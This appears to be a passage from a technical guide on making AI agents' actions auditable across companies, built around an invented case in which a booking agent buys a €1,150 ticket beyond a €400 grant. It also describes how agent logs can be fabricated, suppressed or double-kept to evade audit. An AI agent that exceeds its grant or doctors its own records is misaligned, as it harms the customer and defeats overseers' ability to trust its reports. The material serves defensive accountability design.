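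Some of the stolen records contained further credentials. Cloudflare, one of the victims, learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after the revocation. It found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen support cases, replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse. Revoking the Drift tokens had no effect on those 104, because customers had pasted them into support messages and no delegation chain connected them to Drift. Cloudflare could find them only by searching its own copy of the stolen cases.

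## Keeping records that an outsider can check

Cloudflare could find those tokens because it still had the support cases. An auditor of Ana's ticket likewise depends on what the three companies wrote down at the time. Kühlewind and Birkholz want four types of record from each participant. Their overview also mentions a fifth, the service record, but doesn't add it to the list.

| Record | Who writes it | In Ana's case |
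|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The user's side, or agents in conversation | Ana asks for a refundable return flight at no more than €400 |
| Delegation | The agent that passes on authority | A's agent authorises B's agent to book |
| Authorisation change | Any participant | Ana raises her limit at 10:02: old limit, new limit, cause |
| Action | The agent's side, at the point where the action takes effect | B's agent orders the ticket |
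| Service | The service that received the request | C describes the order as it arrived and the ticket it issued |

Because the records sit in different companies, something has to connect them. In the draft, every request carries an audit context, a small set of labels that travels in HTTP headers or inside an access token. It contains an identifier for the whole task, the identifier of the preceding event, the acting agent, the person it acts for, the delegation chain and the current permissions. For the step from A to B, an abbreviated delegation record might look like this:

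```
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "10:01",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "A's agent",
  "delegatee": "B's agent",
  "scope": ["book-flight"],
  "constraints": {
    "refundable": true,
    "max_price_eur": 400,
    "expires_at": "11:00"
  }
}
```

Every record of Ana's task has the same `trace_id`, and `parent_id` points to the interaction record that contains her request. The draft's field names are placeholders. Its sample gives only an expiry time as a constraint, but the price and refund terms belong in the record as well. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service on either side of a boundary to understand the handover without access to the other side's systems, so a reference to one of A's internal policy numbers would not be enough.

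The labels help an auditor find records, but B could copy Ana's `trace_id` into an unrelated request. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of how different companies' agents coordinate, notes that separate logs may contain both events without giving each party the evidence to verify that the events are connected.

### An agent's account of itself

Only A can say what its agent read, which tools it called and what it asked of B, so the auditor needs A's own account. But that account is self-attested, so A could omit or invent events before signing it.

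*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint that tested the log an agent's harness (the software that runs the agent) keeps about itself, by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications. A cryptographic chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small and artificial, but the result is expected, because the chain can only protect an entry after it is written.

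*Auditable Claims* also distinguishes between contradicting a claim of compliance and supporting one, which is harder. One authenticated action and a complete log of grants can be enough to contradict the claim. In Ana's dispute, if C's record of the €1,150 sale is genuine and no grant in the complete log covers it, someone broke the rules. To support a claim by B that its agent never exceeded a customer's limit, the auditor needs independent records that would show any breach. B's own signed entries cannot serve as those records, however well B protects them.

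*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats each participant's signature on its own segment of the record as a foundational control, because it commits the participant to the record's accuracy even though it does not prove that the action happened. If B signs "customer's limit: €5,000" and A later produces B's signed acknowledgement of a €400 limit, B has contradicted itself.

### Hash chains

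A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible by including the digest of each entry in the next. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, gives an exact construction in an individual Internet-Draft. The first version dates from April 2026, and a second followed on 12 October. Emirdag has a commercial interest. Emirdag (2026), in *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1*, publishes the underlying record format openly for the company VERIDIC, whose own infrastructure for holding such records is proprietary. In the April version, each link is

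cᵢ = SHA-256(dᵢ ‖ cᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ ‖ agent),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, dᵢ is the digest of record i, tᵢ is the time of the action, "agent" is the agent's identifier and ‖ joins the values end to end. If B changes record 3, then d₃ changes, and so do c₃ and every later link.

The chain protects B's records only once an outsider holds one of the links. If B has given c₁₀₀ to a third party, it can't alter any of the records up to that point unnoticed. If B has given out no links, it can rewrite record 3, recompute all the later links and sign them again. Racioppi plans to timestamp batches of entries, which would fix the links at regular intervals, but concedes that an operator can still suppress an entry before the next timestamp. With hourly timestamps, B would have until 11:00 to remove the record of a purchase made at 10:05. Shorter intervals narrow this window, as does having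 a second party sign each entry.

Emirdag's draft also numbers the records, and a verifier must reject a log with a gap in the numbers. The draft presents a gap as evidence of suppression even if someone has compromised the recording software. A gap appears only if the missing record had already received a number. If B's software never creates a record of its request to C, the next event gets the next number and the log looks complete. Each agent also has its own chain, and the order of records across chains is not fixed, so the chains alone do not show whether Ana's change of limit reached A before or after C issued the ticket.

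### Merkle trees

Checking one old entry in a long hash chain is slow. To connect record 5 to the latest link in a chain of a million, the auditor has to recompute every link in between. A Merkle tree reduces this work by combining digests in pairs.

Take eight records, numbered 0 to 7. The log computes a digest of each, combines neighbouring digests to get four new ones, combines those to get two, and combines the last two into a single digest called the root, which it signs. Suppose C's sale is record 7. To prove that it belongs under the root, the log gives the auditor three digests:

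1. the digest of record 6;
2. the combined digest of records 4 and 5;
3. the combined digest of records 0 to 3.

The auditor computes the digest of C's record, combines it with these three digests in turn, and compares the result with the signed root. The three digests form an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of records adds one digest to the proof, so a log of 2ᵏ records needs k digests. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof has 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

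An inclusion proof is just as valid for a false record as for a true one. The auditor also cannot tell from the proof whether the log contains a second record that contradicts the one C presented, or whether C failed to file such a record.

### Receipts from a transparency log

A transparency log is a register, run by someone other than the company that writes the records, to which anyone permitted can add but from which nobody can remove. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general design known as SCITT, which the IETF published as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. They wrote it for software supply chains but say that it applies to other kinds of statement. C would use it as follows:

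1. C signs a statement about the sale. The statement may contain only a digest if the details are sensitive.
2. The log's operator verifies C's signature against its own list of trust roots, and checks that the statement meets its admission rules, which are themselves entries in the log.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log.
4. The operator returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof, in a format that the IETF has standardised separately.

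Anyone who has the operator's public key can verify the receipt offline. The auditor has to accept the operator as one more trust root. But A, B and C can all file with the same log even though they share no root, as long as the operator accepts issuers under all three of their roots.

A receipt proves that C filed this exact statement no later than the time of registration. It would have stopped C from inventing a record of Ana's consent after she complained and passing it off as older, but not from filing the same falsehood at the time of sale. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and that issuers can decline to register some of their statements. They advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This rule forces B to file whatever it wants to rely on, but B can still leave out anything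 that would count against it.

The order of entries is weak evidence too, since a company may sign statements in one order and file them in another. Emirdag requires filing within 300 seconds of the operator's software capturing the action. But the April version sets no limit on the delay between the action and its capture, and the operator supplies both times, so a record of last month's purchase could still meet the requirement.

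Emirdag says that the guarantees are void if one organisation both operates the agent and runs the log, and that two separate organisations can still fabricate or suppress evidence undetected if they collude. If the log's key is stolen, Birkholz and colleagues let the log's operator roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. C should keep its original signed statements as well as the receipts, because it may have to file some of the statements again.

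A company can use SCITT receipts now, but has no agreed format for the agent records inside them. In late November 2026, the IETF status page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed one published standard from the working group and 39 related documents it had not adopted. More than a dozen of those documents have "agent" in the title.

### Witnesses against a double history

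A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to C and the other to the auditor. C's version contains B's order for a business-class ticket, and the auditor's version has an order for a refundable economy ticket in the same position. Both versions have correctly signed roots, and each receipt verifies against the root of its own version. C and the auditor can detect this only by comparing roots.

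Independent witnesses compare the log's roots for auditors. A witness regularly fetches the newest root and asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the log still contains everything it contained at the previous visit, in the same order. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature to the root. An auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of witness signatures an auditor requires strongly affects how many dishonest witnesses an operator needs to maintain two histories. Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and the auditor requires t signatures. Two histories need 2t signatures between them. Each honest witness signs only one history, while a dishonest one may sign both, so at most n + f signatures are available. The operator can maintain two histories only if 2t ≤ n + f. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest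 witness is enough. With a threshold of four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't produce an acceptable root when two witnesses are offline.

A and C could serve as witnesses to a log that holds B's records, since each would be harmed if B altered past entries. RFC 9943 requires inclusion proofs but leaves consistency proofs optional, so anyone choosing a log for this purpose should check whether it offers both. For deployments that need protection from a compromised log, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest filing the same record in several logs and checking that the logs agree.

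Witnesses see only what reaches the log. If B lies consistently to everyone, all of them will sign.

### Attesting the recording software

Hardware attestation applies earlier, when B's software writes the record. A security chip in B's server computes a digest of the recording program as it loads, then signs the digest with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares the digest with the one expected for the published version of the program. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, attestation concerns whether a record is authentic, and the transparency log concerns whether it existed as claimed.

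With attestation, B cannot quietly install a recorder that drops inconvenient events, because the altered program would have a different digest. But the approved program records only the events that pass through it. If B's agent orders the ticket through a browser session on another machine, the recorder will have no entry for the order, even though it is working correctly. Someone also has to read the published program and confirm that it records what it should.

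Racioppi's design prevents calls from bypassing the log by sending them all through a proxy and having the services accept connections only from that proxy. Within one company, this gives good reason to consider the log complete. Between companies, C would have to refuse every order from B that didn't come through the proxy, including orders from B's human staff.

The manufacturer is another trust root, and B physically holds the chip whose key is supposed to constrain B. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. With such a key, an attacker could vouch for software that was not running. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest having more than one verifier assess the evidence. They also consider the absence of attestation worth recording, so that an auditor can tell a record that was never attested from one whose attestation has gone missing.

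### Records on both sides of a boundary

A company that omits a record from its own log can still be caught by someone else's. Whenever a request crosses from one company to another, the sender and the receiver should each record it. The flight case has two such boundaries, which should leave four records:

| Boundary | Sender's record | Receiver's record |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A sent: refundable, at most €400 | B received: refundable, at most €400 |
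| B to C | B sent: business class, €1,150 | C received: business class, €1,150 |

A chain with m boundaries should leave 2m records for each request that passes through the whole chain. If B withholds its record of A's request, the auditor finds three records and knows where the fourth should be. Ana's instruction to A crosses another boundary. If her phone keeps its own copy, A cannot hide the message in which she changed her limit.

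When a record is missing, B may have suppressed its half, A may have invented a request it never sent, or the message may have been lost on the way. A signed acknowledgement resolves most of this uncertainty. When B receives A's request, it signs the request's digest and returns the signature, which A stores. B can then no longer deny having received the request. If no acknowledgement comes, A should treat the task as not delegated. Liu and Yu's co-signed handovers, described earlier, serve the same purpose.

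*Notarized Agents* (2026) builds on receipts that the receiving service signs. In several of the other agent receipt schemes it reviews, including the open specification Agent Receipts, the signing key is on the side of the company that operates the agent, so the receipt is self-attested. In Ana's case, a receipt that B signs for its own order adds little to B's log, but one that C signs gives the auditor a second source.

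The check also has to be compulsory. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts of this kind on artificial workflows. The verifier rejected all 700 receipts that had valid signatures but altered contents. It also accepted 100 messages without receipts, all in a mode that made receipts optional. Under such a rule, a company could hide a message by not issuing a receipt. The tests used one receiving gateway per workflow, so they provide little evidence of how separate companies would handle lost or late receipts.

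Comparing paired records can expose an omission by one company, but not one that both companies agree to make. Suppose C warned B that the fare was non-refundable and B told C to proceed anyway. If both delete their records of that exchange, neither copy is left to show that the other is missing. The ticket is harder to hide, because Ana has it and her bank has a record of the charge. An auditor should therefore start with events that left evidence outside the suspected companies, then look for the records that should accompany them. Paired records also can't show what happened inside B between receiving €400 and sending €1,150, because they only cover what passes between companies.

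### What B will not show A

B has legitimate reasons to withhold some of this material from A, such as the fares it negotiates with C, its other customers and the limit on its trade account. It is best to decide who may see what during design, before the first record is written, because a company cannot take back details it has already sent to others or filed in a log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the audit context reveals the existence and rough size of a workflow, all earlier participants, and how the steps are connected. They suggest that a company could replace the delegation chain at its boundary with a meaningless identifier and record what it stands for in its own store. C would then see a reference number instead of the names of Ana and A, but the auditor could follow the chain only if B, the suspect, opened its store. They also suggest that B could encrypt the identifiers to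 a named auditor, who could then read them without B's help, while C could not.

Companies often file a digest in place of sensitive content, but a digest doesn't hide content that is easy to guess. There are only 500,000 prices in whole cents up to €5,000, so a laptop can compute the digest of each in under a second and find the one that matches. The April version of Emirdag's draft has this weakness. When an operator removes a value from a record, it leaves a "redaction receipt" with the value's plain SHA-256 digest, and the format has no field for anything that would prevent guessing. The draft requires at least one such receipt for payments, where the hidden value may well be a price.

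The remedy is a salt, a long random value that B adds before computing the digest:

d = SHA-256(salt ‖ "price" ‖ "1150.00")

With a 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each price. Salted digests also allow selective disclosure. B signs a record in which every field appears as a salted digest, then gives the auditor only the salts and values for the price and refund terms. The auditor recomputes those two digests and confirms that they were in the signed record, without learning anything about the other fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) offers a coarser version, in which the recorder encrypts every event and the operator can disclose individual events. Completeness is explicitly not one of that system's goals. Selective disclosure makes omissions easier to excuse because B chooses what to reveal, so the rules should specify which fields an auditor may demand.

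Sometimes the auditor needs only a fact about a hidden value. Suppose A's contract limits B's commission to 10% of C's fare, B charges Ana €390, and B won't reveal the fare. C can sign a commitment to the fare p, which fixes the number while concealing it, much like a salted digest. B can then prove to A that 390 ≤ 1.1p with a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't disclose p. If the fare was €360, the limit is €396 and B can produce the proof.

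C's signature is essential because, if B made the commitment itself, it could commit to a false fare of €380 and prove a true statement about that fare. Someone must also express the condition in exact mathematical form, which is easy for a price limit but much harder for "refundable". For most disputes over a single ticket, showing the fare to an auditor bound by confidentiality would be simpler and cheaper.

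### Retention periods and lost keys

A chain of evidence is complete only until the first necessary record is deleted. If A keeps records for seven years, B for one and C for five, an auditor who starts work 18 months after the purchase has A's and C's records of their boundaries with B, but nothing from B itself. Emirdag's records carry a retention label, with options from one year to seven, but the label is informational and doesn't oblige anyone to keep the records that long.

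The companies can agree by contract on a common minimum retention period, separate from any period the law imposes. They can also exchange signed acknowledgements at the time, so that A still holds B's signature after B has deleted its own copy. These acknowledgements do not cover B's internal record connecting A's request to the order at C, so B has to keep that record for as long as the longest dispute may take, or deposit an encrypted copy with a custodian.

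Deleting old entries from a chained log can also damage the record that remains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a company two options. It can keep the Merkle roots and inclusion proofs for the deleted entries, or it can accept a date before which nobody can check the set as a whole. The proofs take up little space, and they also help in audits across companies. If B has deleted A's request but kept its digest and proof, the auditor can still check A's copy against them.

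Nobody can remove an entry from a transparency log, but Ana may be entitled to have her personal data erased. Companies can avoid most of this problem by filing only salted digests in the log. When B erases the record, it also destroys the salt, so nobody can use the digest to test guesses about her trip. B should not do this while a dispute is open, because doing so also makes the evidence unusable.

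Lost keys have different effects depending on the key:

- If B loses a private signing key, it can't sign new records with it, but old signatures still verify.
- If nobody has kept the matching public key, the auditor can no longer verify B's old signatures. Emirdag requires operators to replace signing keys at least once a year and the log to keep the previous ones. Seven years of records therefore involve at least seven public keys for each company.
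- If B loses a decryption key, it loses the content of its encrypted records. The digests and receipts remain valid, but they prove only that B once filed something.
- If B loses a salt, it can still read the value but can no longer show that the value matches the digest it signed.

Backups of decryption keys and salts therefore matter as much as backups of the records, and B should store them separately from the data they protect. B can also split a decryption key among itself, the custodian and an outside auditor so that any two of them can rebuild it. The records then stay readable if any one share is lost, but the custodian and the auditor could together read them without B's consent.

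## Joining the records and reporting the result

Suppose the dispute over Ana's ticket goes to an auditor, and A, B and C each hand over the records they still have. The auditor can work through them in eight steps:

1. Collect the records. Before reading any of them, list what a complete set would contain and which company should supply each item.
2. Check each record under its own trust root, including the signature, the certificates above the key and any receipt from a transparency log.
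3. Decide which issuers to accept, and for which claims. A valid signature from B does not make B a source for what Ana wanted.
4. Confirm that the records concern the same action.
5. Test containment link by link. Each grant must lie within the one before it, and the ticket must lie within the last.
6. Check that every grant was in force, and every key unrevoked, at the moment of the action.
7. Look for missing counterparts. Each request that crossed from one company to another should have left a record on both sides.
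8. Report the result of each check, followed by the conclusion that the checks support.

Step 4 has to come before step 5. If B's order was for another traveller and the auditor compared it with Ana's €400 limit, the auditor would report a breach that never happened. The auditor checks for missing counterparts late in the process because the joined records are needed to work out how many crossings there were. If a missing record turns up, the auditor takes it back to step 2.

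The list in step 1 can decide the case, because if it doesn't require A's own copy of the request to B, there will be nothing to check B's account of that request against. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, July 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on how to verify such sets of records, calls the list a manifest. It names the required records, the company that should supply each, the order in which they refer to one another, and the rule for combining the results. When two companies hold different manifests, the verifier has to know beforehand which one controls, and B may not supply a record that the controlling manifest assigns to A. Mih also wants any signed result to include a digest of the manifest, so that parties who disagree can first check whether they applied the same one. The draft leaves the rules for reconciling rival manifests to a later version, so for now a contract,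 a court or a card network would have to choose between them.

### Four questions without a common root

The most detailed proposal for steps 2 to 5 is *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft dated 16 August 2026 that expires on 17 February 2027. It divides the auditor's problem into four questions and gives each a label.

| Question | Label | In Ana's case | What a "yes" leaves open |
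|---|---|---|---|
| Was the agent permitted to act? | CAN | Did a grant cover this ticket? | Which person approved it |
| Which human authorised this exact action? | WHO | Did Ana approve this ticket? | Whether her approval was sufficient |
| What did the agent do? | WHAT | What did B's agent order, and what did C reply? | Whether anyone had permitted it |
| Did the software enforce its rules correctly? | AUDIT | Did B's system apply its price check to this order? | Whether the rules were adequate |

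Each question has its own record, and each record can have its own trust root. Ana's approval might depend on a key in her phone, the grant on A's root, and the evidence of enforcement on a chip manufacturer's root. The verifier checks each record separately, then joins them through a digest of the action. A, B and C therefore don't have to accept one another's roots, though the auditor still needs grounds for accepting all of them. Some actions need fewer than four answers. A fare enquiry, for example, hardly needs a named human's approval.

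Mih and colleagues distinguish two findings about a human approval. An approval is "verified" if the signature fits the key and covers the action. It is "accepted" only if the relying party also has reason to trust the person behind the key, usually because it confirmed the key in some other way. An auditor who has only a public key labelled "Ana" can report the approval as verified but not as accepted.

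The approval must also come before the action, which is hard to show. Suppose a trusted timestamping service confirms that Ana signed at 10:04, and C's record gives the sale time as 10:05. The service did not observe the sale, so C might have issued the ticket at 10:03. Mih and colleagues require a source that observed both events, or two records that can be related closely enough to put the events in order. C could provide such a source by checking Ana's approval before it sells and signing a sale record that contains the approval's digest.

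Records of what the agent did separate an attempt from its result. B may record that C issued a ticket only if B holds a digest of the reply it received. Without a reply, the record has to stay at "sent, unconfirmed", even if B's software treats the ticket as issued. B must also record refusals, errors and timeouts.

### Three digests and their contexts

A digest can identify several different things, so the draft defines three roles for it:

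- The subject digest identifies the action, such as the purchase of a business-class ticket at €1,150 under order 88.
- The authority-reference digest identifies the exact piece of evidence behind an answer, such as the grant that A signed.
- The receipt-payload digest identifies the exact bytes that someone filed with a transparency log.

These values will normally differ, even when all three concern Ana's ticket. If C files a sale record that mentions B's order, the log's receipt covers the sale record, but it does not cover the wording of B's order unless the signed part of C's record contains that order's digest.

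Two digests in the same role may still not be comparable. Suppose B computes a digest over the fare class, price and refund terms, and C adds the seat number. Both describe the same ticket, but the digests have nothing in common. The verifier therefore needs to know the full context of each digest:

- the format and its version;
- the fields that the digest covers;
- the rule for turning those fields into bytes;
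- the hash function;
- any label added before hashing, which stops a digest made for one purpose from serving another;
- the encoding and written form of the result.

If an item is missing, the verifier must not fill it in with its own default. Equal values count as a join only when their contexts are compatible and someone has shown that the underlying bytes are identical.

The written form causes more trouble than one would expect. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long. People usually write it as 64 characters, two for each byte, and some formats put the name of the hash function in front. One digest from the draft, which begins a89fbd when written out, looks like this to a program:

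| Form | Length in bytes | First three bytes, as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32 | 168, 159, 189 |
| Text | 64 | 97, 56, 57 (the characters "a89") |
| Text with the prefix "sha256:" | 71 | 115, 104, 97 (the characters "sha") |

A program that compares these byte by byte reports three different values. Converting one form to another is easy and harmless if both formats state which form they use. The error becomes hard to find when one company hashes the raw bytes again and another hashes the text, because the two new digests are unrelated and neither shows what went wrong. In slides from the IETF's July meeting in Vienna (IETF, 2026), Mih reports that one project had to compute a digest from an identifier's bytes rather than its text, a rule he describes as "found the hard way".

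Prices and times need a context too. Suppose B records €1,150.00 including tax, and C records a net fare of €1,045.45, with tax at 10%. C's gross price is €1,149.995, which rounds to B's figure. Mih and colleagues let the verifier make this conversion only if both records point to the same published conversion rule, including the rounding. With such a rule, the two prices are "reconciled". Without one, the result is "indeterminate", because the verifier can't tell whether C's figure includes tax. If both companies declare gross prices and C's record shows €990, the records are "divergent" by €160. The verifier must report a divergence as a finding about the two accounts, not as a faulty signature or a corrupted file.

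### When a signed cross-reference has to replace equality

B and C may use formats that never produce the same bytes for the same purchase. The digests will then differ even if neither company makes a mistake, so somebody has to sign a statement connecting them. In effect, the statement reads "the order with digest d₁ in format P and the sale with digest d₂ in format Q concern the same purchase".

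Anyone with the underlying bytes can recompute a digest and confirm a match, but a cross-reference is only as reliable as its signer. If B alone signs the connection between A's request and the order to C, the connection is self-attested, and B is the company under suspicion. A cross-reference signed by both B and C would be much better evidence, for the same reason that Liu and Yu want both companies to sign a handover. Mih and colleagues require cryptographic protection for the cross-reference but do not say which party should sign it, so whoever writes the manifest should decide.

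Mih and colleagues had first hoped to rely on equality throughout. Their version of 5 July required everyone to use the same construction, which put the action's fields into a fixed order and notation with a published procedure called JCS and then took the SHA-256 digest of the result. Six weeks later they dropped that requirement and let each format define its own construction.

### A payment with a €500 limit

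The August draft includes a payment example with "frozen" inputs, meaning that the authors fixed the exact bytes in advance so that several programs could process the same ones. An agent wants to pay an invoice from a company called acme-corp. It presents a credential in a format called MachineMandate, valid from 18 to 24 July 2026, with a spending limit of 50,000 cents. One request is for 25,000 cents and the other for 75,000. The verifier makes four checks:

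| Check | Request for €250 | Request for €750 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference leads to the expected credential, 1,190 bytes long | pass | pass |
| The credential is valid, and the agent presenting it is its holder | pass | pass |
| The description of the action matches the digest in the credential | pass | pass |
| The amount is within the €500 limit | pass | fail |
| Decision, if the relying party's own policy agrees | allow | deny |

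In the third row, the description is only 91 bytes long, and its digest does not cover the requested amount. The description does contain the text "eur:250", but under the format this is an opaque label that no verifier may read as a price. The €750 request therefore matches a description with "250" in it. A relying party that stopped checking once the digests matched would pay €750 on a credential limited to €500, so joining records and testing containment have to remain separate steps.

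The table lists the results the authors expect from a correct verifier, and they describe the credential as a research artefact. Its keys are synthetic. The test system has no revocation service or store of used credentials, so nothing would stop the agent from presenting the same credential for a second payment of €250. The public code for MachineMandate also contains a demonstration with a different description of the action, which does include the amount, so its digests cannot be compared with those from the frozen example, although both use SHA-256.

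### Separate results and unknown ones

It would be convenient to reduce all this to a single "authorised" or "not authorised". Mih and colleagues forbid it. Each check has to return one of five values:

- "pass", if the verifier made the check and the condition held;
- "fail", if it made the check and the condition did not hold;
- "not evaluated", if it did not attempt the check, for instance because an earlier one had failed;
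- "unsupported", if the verifier's software does not implement the format or rule concerned;
- "indeterminate", if it can read the records but cannot settle the question from them.

The last four have the same consequence for a relying party deciding whether to act. C should refuse an order whether the price check failed or never ran. An auditor working afterwards needs to distinguish them, because only a check that ran and failed is evidence of a breach. Suppose the verifier finds that the signature on the €250 request is invalid and stops there. If it then reports the amount as "denied", a reader will conclude that the agent tried to overspend, although nobody compared the amount with the limit.

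Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute, who co-wrote the draft, gave another example in slides the IETF published. A record has a valid signature and a valid log receipt. The evidence about the computer that produced it also has a valid signature, but it responds to an old challenge, so it doesn't show the computer's present state. The combined claim that a properly checked computer produced the record therefore fails, although the record itself is still valid. Sokolov advises keeping the verified record, denying the claim about the computer, and reporting which part failed and why.

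The auditor still needs a rule for the chain as a whole. For this purpose "not evaluated", "unsupported" and "indeterminate" all count as unknown. If the results have the order fail < unknown < pass, and r₁, …, rₙ are the results of the checks that the chain requires, then

chain result = min(r₁, …, rₙ).

The chain fails if any link fails. If no link fails but at least one is unknown, the chain is unknown. Stephen Kleene introduced this way of combining three truth values in 1938.

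Suppose C had sold Ana a refundable ticket for €390, and B had deleted its records. The evidence would show that the ticket met Ana's recorded conditions. That isn't enough to pass the chain, because B's agent could have bought the ticket under another customer's grant, or through its trade account before A asked for anything. Whether Ana's authority reached C through A and B would remain unknown, and an average over the links (say, "90% verified") would conceal that. Ana may not care, since she has the ticket she wanted, but a regulator examining how B uses its trade account would.

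The August draft is not entirely consistent about incompatible formats. Mih and colleagues treat an incompatible format label as a failed join in their general rules, but in their test cases they expect "indeterminate" for an incompatible digest context. A relying party refuses in either case. For an audit, "indeterminate" is the better reading, because incompatible formats do not show that two records describe different purchases.

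### The results for Ana's ticket

In this invented case, the auditor receives the following evidence. A supplies Ana's instruction, A's grant to B and B's signed acknowledgement. B supplies a signed record that connects A's request to order 88. B also says that Ana accepted the more expensive, non-refundable fare by telephone at 10:04, but it has no recording of the call, and Ana denies that the call took place. C supplies the order as it arrived and its record of the sale at 10:05.

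| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The signatures of A, B and C are valid | pass | Each verifies under its own root |
| A's request led to order 88 | pass | B is an accepted source for requests it received and sent, and its record contains the digest of A's request |
| Order 88 and C's sale are the same purchase | pass | The order number, fare class and gross price agree |
| A's grant lies within Ana's instruction | pass | Both are for a refundable fare of at most €400 |
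| B's order lies within A's grant | fail | The price is €1,150, and the fare is non-refundable |
| C's sale lies within B's order | pass | Both are for business class at €1,150 |
| A's grant was in force at 10:05 | pass | It expired at 11:00, and A's status list shows no withdrawal |
| Ana accepted this fare before the sale | indeterminate | B asserts it and Ana denies it, with no independent record |
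| B's system applied its price check | not evaluated | B supplied no evidence from its server |

The chain from Ana through A and B to C fails at the fifth row because the grant that A passed on never covered this ticket. That is true whether or not the telephone call took place. The call would have given B separate authority directly from Ana, but the records do not settle whether it happened. An auditor needs to report both findings, because "unauthorised" alone would decide the dispute about the call without evidence, and "undecided" alone would hide that B ordered outside A's grant. The remaining question is whether Ana authorised B by telephone, and whoever judges the case might well expect B to prove the call, since only B asserts it.

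### Missing, stale and conflicting evidence

Nobuo Aoki, of a Japanese graduate university, addresses the same task for supply chains, where a buyer might have to combine statements about a device's firmware, its components and its updates. In an individual draft of 7 July, Aoki (2026), in *Composite Evidence Verification for SCITT Statement Graphs*, groups the work into four kinds of check. They cover the statements themselves, their receipts from a transparency log, the relationships between statements, and the policy on issuers and freshness. Agents are not the subject, but the result codes fit Ana's case well. Besides "pass", "fail", "warning", "unknown" and "not applicable", a verifier can return three codes that explain a gap:

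- "missing", if a required record is absent, such as B's copy of A's request;
- "stale", if evidence is older than the rules allow;
- "conflict", if two statements contradict each other, as B's and Ana's do about the call.

In one example, the rules for an internet-connected device accept evidence about its software for 24 hours and a statement about known vulnerabilities for seven days.

The auditor can use these codes to decide whether to request a missing record, fetch a newer copy of a stale one, or question both sides about a conflict. The five values in the August draft instead show how far a check got. It makes sense to record both, for example "indeterminate: conflict" for the telephone call. Aoki has not yet settled which problem a verifier should report first when it finds several.

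Aoki is also stricter about completeness. Whoever presents the evidence may leave out a contradictory statement, an old revocation or a newer version. A verifier that cannot check for such omissions should return "unknown" instead of "pass", unless the rules define the supplied records as the complete set. Across companies, the auditor can rarely rule out omissions, so this rule would change most "pass" results to "unknown". The rule is right for a broad claim such as "Ana never changed her instruction". The verifier can still return "pass" or "fail" for a claim about the records supplied, such as "B's order exceeded the grant that A produced".

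The bilateral checks in step 7 reduce the problem. In another draft by Mih, hosted by the IETF, each organisation keeps signed proof of the other's part of an exchange, much like the signed acknowledgement that A stores. Mih cautions in the conformance draft that an acknowledgement like B's shows that B received A's request, but not that B agreed with it. If the manifest requires both companies to attest to what happened, the acknowledgement alone does not meet that requirement.

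### Testing the verifiers

Auditors could also reach different results because their software works differently. Mih therefore treats verification as a function of the exact bytes of the records, the manifest, the rules for comparing records, and fixed versions of any tables of equivalent terms. Two correct programs with identical inputs must produce identical outputs. A language model may not supply any part of the answer during verification, although the records can include a model's earlier output.

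His worked example joins a permission record to a record of what an agent did. The permission format has three words for its verdicts, "granted", "rejected" and "granted_with_conditions", and a published table translates each into a common term. There are three tests:

1. The permission says "granted", the agent's record says "completed", and the digests match. The verifier must accept.
2. The agent's record cites a different permission. The verifier must not accept, and it must name the join as the reason.
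3. The permission says "approved", which is not in the table. The verifier must refuse and report the unknown word, however obvious its meaning seems.

Mih summarises the last rule as "unknown never grades up". The tester also pairs each defective case with a copy in which only the defect is repaired. When "granted" replaces the unknown word "approved", the verifier must accept. If it still refuses, something other than the unknown word caused the refusal, and the original test did not show that the verifier follows the rule. The method is sound, but Mih leaves the manifest's format, the procedure for generating tests and the full analysis of attacks to later versions.

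Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol has produced a set of tests for the August draft on the same pattern. It has 27 cases, consisting of one correct case, 13 defective ones and a repaired version of each defective one. Mih and colleagues call the set a candidate. It was built for the July version, and nobody outside Schrock's company had yet returned a completed report on it. Mih and colleagues regard a test as final only when two programs maintained by different parties have processed the same bytes and produced every expected result. Even then, passing shows only that a program handles those cases.

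### What the trials have shown so far

The developers held a trial at IETF 126 in Vienna in July. Mih reports in the IETF slides that seven independent parties took part, four separate code bases computed identical bytes, and two sets of cross-checks succeeded in 6 of 6 and 24 of 24 cases. Mih was an organiser and had his own format in the trial. The results show that several developers could reproduce one another's digests and check one another's records, but not that anyone had joined a full chain.

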